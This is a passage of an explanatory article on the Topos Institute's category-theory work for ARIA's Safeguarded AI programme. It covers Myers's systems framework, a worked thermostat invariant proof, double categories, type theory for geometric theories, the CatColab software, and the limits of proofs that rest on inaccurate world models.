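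Myers had been expected to integrate all the teams' formalisms, which Baez thought would be a huge job. After the change, the main project had three components: software for programming with category theory, Myers's framework for building systems from parts, and example applications. Before the change, David Corfield, another researcher with ARIA funding, had already put Myers's framework "at the centre of our approach" in *Category-theoretic systems theory* (2025).

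### A room and a thermostat

Myers, in *Towards a Foundation for General Systems Theory*, divides the subject into designing complex systems, analysing their behaviour, and specifying what they should do and checking that they do it. All of this starts with an open system, meaning one that can exchange information with its surroundings. A simple kind has a set of states S, a set of inputs I and a set of outputs O, with two functions:

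- The readout, S → O, gives the output for each state.
- The update, S × I → S, gives the next state from the current state and input.

One example is a room with a thermostat. The room's state is its temperature T, which is also its output. Its input is q, which is 1 when the heating is on and 0 when it is off. At each step the new temperature is T′ = 0.9T + 1 + 2q. The room would settle at 10°C with the heating always off and at 30°C with it always on.

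The thermostat has q as its state and output, and T as its input. It sets q′ = 1 if T is below 19 and q′ = 0 if T is above 21. Otherwise it leaves q unchanged.

Wiring the two together means sending each one's output to the other's input. The result is a single system whose state is the pair (T, q). Starting from 18°C with the heating on, it runs as follows:

| Step | Temperature (°C) | Heating |
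|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 18.00 | on |
| 1 | 19.20 | on |
| 2 | 20.28 | on |
| 3 | 21.25 | on |
| 4 | 22.13 | off |
| 5 | 20.91 | off |
| 6 | 19.82 | off |
| 7 | 18.84 | off |
| 8 | 17.96 | on |

The room overshoots both thresholds because the thermostat reacts one step late. Suppose the specification is that the temperature must stay between 17.29°C and 22.71°C. Running the model for longer can't prove this, because the next step might always be the one that breaks the rule. An invariant can prove it. This is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Here it is:

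- When the heating is on, 17.29 ≤ T ≤ 21.9.
- When the heating is off, 18.1 ≤ T ≤ 22.71.

The starting state satisfies the invariant, and there are only four cases to check:

- **On, at most 21°C:** the heating stays on. The next temperature is at least 0.9 × 17.29 + 3 = 18.561 and at most 0.9 × 21 + 3 = 21.9.
- **On, above 21°C:** the heating goes off. The next temperature is above 21.9 and at most 0.9 × 21.9 + 3 = 22.71.
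- **Off, at least 19°C:** the heating stays off. The next temperature is at least 0.9 × 19 + 1 = 18.1 and at most 0.9 × 22.71 + 1 = 21.439.
- **Off, below 19°C:** the heating comes on. The next temperature is at least 0.9 × 18.1 + 1 = 17.29 and below 18.1.

In every case the new temperature is within the range for the new heating setting, so the room's temperature never leaves the permitted range. The invariant serves as the certificate. In a realistic system an AI might take a long time to find suitable numbers, but the checker would still only have to check the cases.

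This proof looks at the room and thermostat together because some combinations of their states never occur. The room can be at 17.5°C and the heating can be off, but never both at once, because the heating is off only at 18.1°C or above. A proof that listed each part's states separately and allowed every combination would have to include 17.5°C with the heating off. The next temperature would be 16.75°C, so the proof would fail even though the system is safe.

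Any complete history of the room does combine with any complete history of the thermostat to make a history of the pair, provided the two match on what passed along the wires. In a 2024 postdoc advert, the Topos Institute proposed checking large models by relating systems to their behaviour in a way that preserves how the parts fit together.

Another approach is assume-guarantee reasoning, which Topos Institute added to the project's description in 2025. You prove something about one part by assuming something about the others, then show that the assumption holds. For example, if the room starts in the permitted range and the heating is never off below 18.1°C, the room never falls below 17.29°C. You still have to show that the thermostat never leaves the heating off below 18.1°C when it is connected to the room. Capucci and Myers published a paper in April 2026 on using this reasoning with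 Lyapunov functions, which are energy-like quantities that engineers use to prove that a system is stable.

### Why Myers uses double categories

Engineers also need to compare models. Suppose a second model of the room tracks total heating costs as well as the temperature. Ignoring the costs turns it into the first model. This is a map between systems because you get the same result whether you ignore the costs before or after an update, and the two models' outputs agree. So the temperature limits proved for the simple room also hold for the detailed one when it is connected to the same thermostat.

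Myers uses the two kinds of arrow in a double category for wiring and for comparison. A double category also has squares, which record when the two are compatible. In this example, a square records that simplifying the room and then connecting the thermostat gives the same result as connecting the thermostat and then simplifying. With enough squares like this, an engineer could replace one part of a large model without rechecking the whole model.

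In the fuller version of the framework in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025), the double category contains interfaces, which are the inputs and outputs through which systems connect, and the ways of wiring them together. The systems form a separate structure, called a module, on which the wirings act. "Operadic" refers to operads, which describe operations that combine any number of things at once.

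The paper's two detailed examples are Moore machines, such as the room and thermostat, and open Petri nets. Open Petri nets are diagrams of processes that use up some things and produce others, such as chemical reactions. The framework also covers systems that connect by sharing a variable, which is closer to how an ocean model and an atmosphere model might both refer to the same water.

Capucci, whose own ARIA project is about specification languages, said in a comment on Baez's post that much of the category theorists' work combined existing methods, and that the innovation was mostly in "doing all of it at once". That is still difficult because the methods come from fields with different ideas of what a system is.

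Certificates are a more recent part of the theory. Amitai Nachmany's *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS* (2026), presented at an Oxford seminar in August 2026, related Myers's framework to hyperdoctrines, which use categories to organise logic. The aim was to attach certificates to systems and reason about them formally. Nachmany only sketched how to extend this to other logics.

### Type theory

The Oxford type theorists want a formal language for geometric theories. Such a theory lists some kinds of object and the axioms they obey, using a restricted logic that still allows "or" statements with infinitely many alternatives. Each geometric theory has a classifying topos, which contains a generic example of the theory. In a June 2026 post for Topos Institute, Riley tackles the problem that mathematicians are often imprecise about how a theory refers to the ordinary world of sets.

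Rings, which are number systems with addition and multiplication, show the difficulty. In clock arithmetic, twelve 1s add up to 0. To say that no number of 1s adds up to 0 in a ring, you need infinitely many axioms, one for each number of 1s. Riley's notation expresses them all in one line containing a variable n, and keeps n, an ordinary whole number, separate from the elements of the ring. To say that some number of 1s does add up to 0, you need an infinite "or", and Riley adds a special construction for that.

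Riley proposes two designs for the language. One keeps the traditional list of objects and axioms but separates the ordinary mathematics from the theory's own. The other, which is more radical, builds theories out of types, using ideas from Lynch. Both still had unsolved problems, and Riley asked readers for suggestions.

This could help with ARIA's goal of a common foundation for many specialised modelling languages, but it may not be part of the ARIA project. In Topos Institute's *Postdoctoral Researcher [UK-2026-TTT]* (2026), Topos said a grant would pay for the type theory job but didn't name the funder. Two years of funding from February 2026 would also run slightly past the planned end of Safeguarded AI.

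### CatColab

CatColab is the part of this work that people outside mathematics are most likely to use. Topos introduced it in October 2024, and it had reached version 0.6 by June 2026. According to its project description, CatColab should let people work with the concepts of their own field without specialised technical training.

A recent CatColab feature grew out of a conversation at a January 2026 workshop on global health that Hosgood helped organise. Hosgood described the research behind it in Topos Institute's *Extending mass-action semantics, Part 1* (2026). Mass action is a rule for turning a diagram of a process into equations. In a simple epidemic model, new infections are proportional to the number of susceptible people multiplied by the number of infectious people. With a daily rate of 0.0003, 990 susceptible people and 10 infectious people would produce about three new infections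 a day.

Topos is also exploring how people could build models with the help of language models. Evan Patterson, a Topos researcher, published a two-part post called "Changing the frame" in September and October 2026. An Ink & Switch essay with the same title argues that language models make strict rules more useful. Language models can produce code quickly, but they tend to take the easiest route and gradually make a project less coherent. The essay proposes software that enforces strict rules about what a model may contain, while making those rules easy to change.

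The essay's main example uses a US government sample of airline itineraries. A "ticket" covers a whole itinerary, a "market" covers one direction of travel, and a "coupon" covers a single flight. The language model drafts a schema, which describes the tables and the links between them, and imports the data. A conventional program then checks that every link points to an existing entry.

Next, the user adds stricter rules. For example, a coupon links to its ticket both directly and through its market, and both routes should lead to the same ticket. The program tests this for every flight. If it holds, the direct link is redundant and the user can delete it. Language models were good at suggesting further rules, many but not all of which fitted the data. This is a small version of Safeguarded AI's method, in which an AI makes proposals and a more reliable program checks them. However, the program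 here checks existing data, which is much easier than proving how a machine will behave in future.

The essay confirms that ARIA supports CatColab, but it doesn't say which Topos body holds the grant or who leads the project. Ink & Switch's *Tenfold* names the Topos Institute as the team working on it. This name could mean the Berkeley organisation, but Topos also uses it in its Oxford job adverts. The principal research engineer's job suggests that at least some of the software work is done in Oxford.

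### When the world model is wrong

The main objection to the programme's method is that a proof may not hold for the real system if its world model is inaccurate. Suppose someone opens a window and the room cools faster, so that the 0.9 in its equation becomes 0.85. From 19°C with the heating off, the temperature falls to 17.15°C and then to about 15.6°C before the heating warms the room again. The earlier proof is still correct for a room with the window shut, but it doesn't cover this case.

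One response is to include the uncertainty in the model. If the number could be anything from 0.85 to 0.9 at each step, a similar proof shows that the temperature stays between about 15.6°C and 22.7°C. That guarantee is weaker but covers more situations. If the room has to stay above 17°C, the engineer knows that this thermostat isn't good enough.

Dalrymple and colleagues take this general approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They treat every guarantee as relative to a world model, and want the model to represent what its makers don't know. ARIA wants its modelling languages to handle uncertainty whether or not people can express it as probabilities. It also proposes checking observations against the model while a system is running. If the room cooled from 19°C to 16°C in one step, even the wider model would be wrong, and a backup controller could take over.

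This is a good answer for thermostats and perhaps for power grids, where engineers know a lot about what can go wrong. It is much less convincing for an AI that interacts freely with people, because nobody can reliably model how people will respond. Monitoring may also detect a problem only after the harm has begun. ARIA accepts that, as AI does more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and it is funding tools to help people examine them.

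The switch to cybersecurity makes the problem more manageable, although ARIA gives other reasons for the switch. A programming language has exact rules, so a world model of a program can be far more accurate than one of a hospital or an economy. ARIA cites an earlier US project in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter with people on board. Even so, a proof about the software wouldn't cover a hardware fault missing from the model.

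### Results so far

Topos has produced papers on the theory, designs for a type theory, and working software. It demonstrated CatColab to about 50 category theorists and software engineers at a programme meeting in Bristol in August 2025. In September 2026, Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were supposed to finish a 300-page "thesis" explaining the whole framework, according to Azimuth. The Topos Institute had not announced it in the title of any blog post by 25 November.

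Topos doesn't seem to have used any of this work to check a real AI system. The closest published example is the one with airline data, in which a program checked a language model's suggestions. In mid-2026, ARIA was still inviting teams to apply to build Safeguarded AI's cybersecurity demonstrations.
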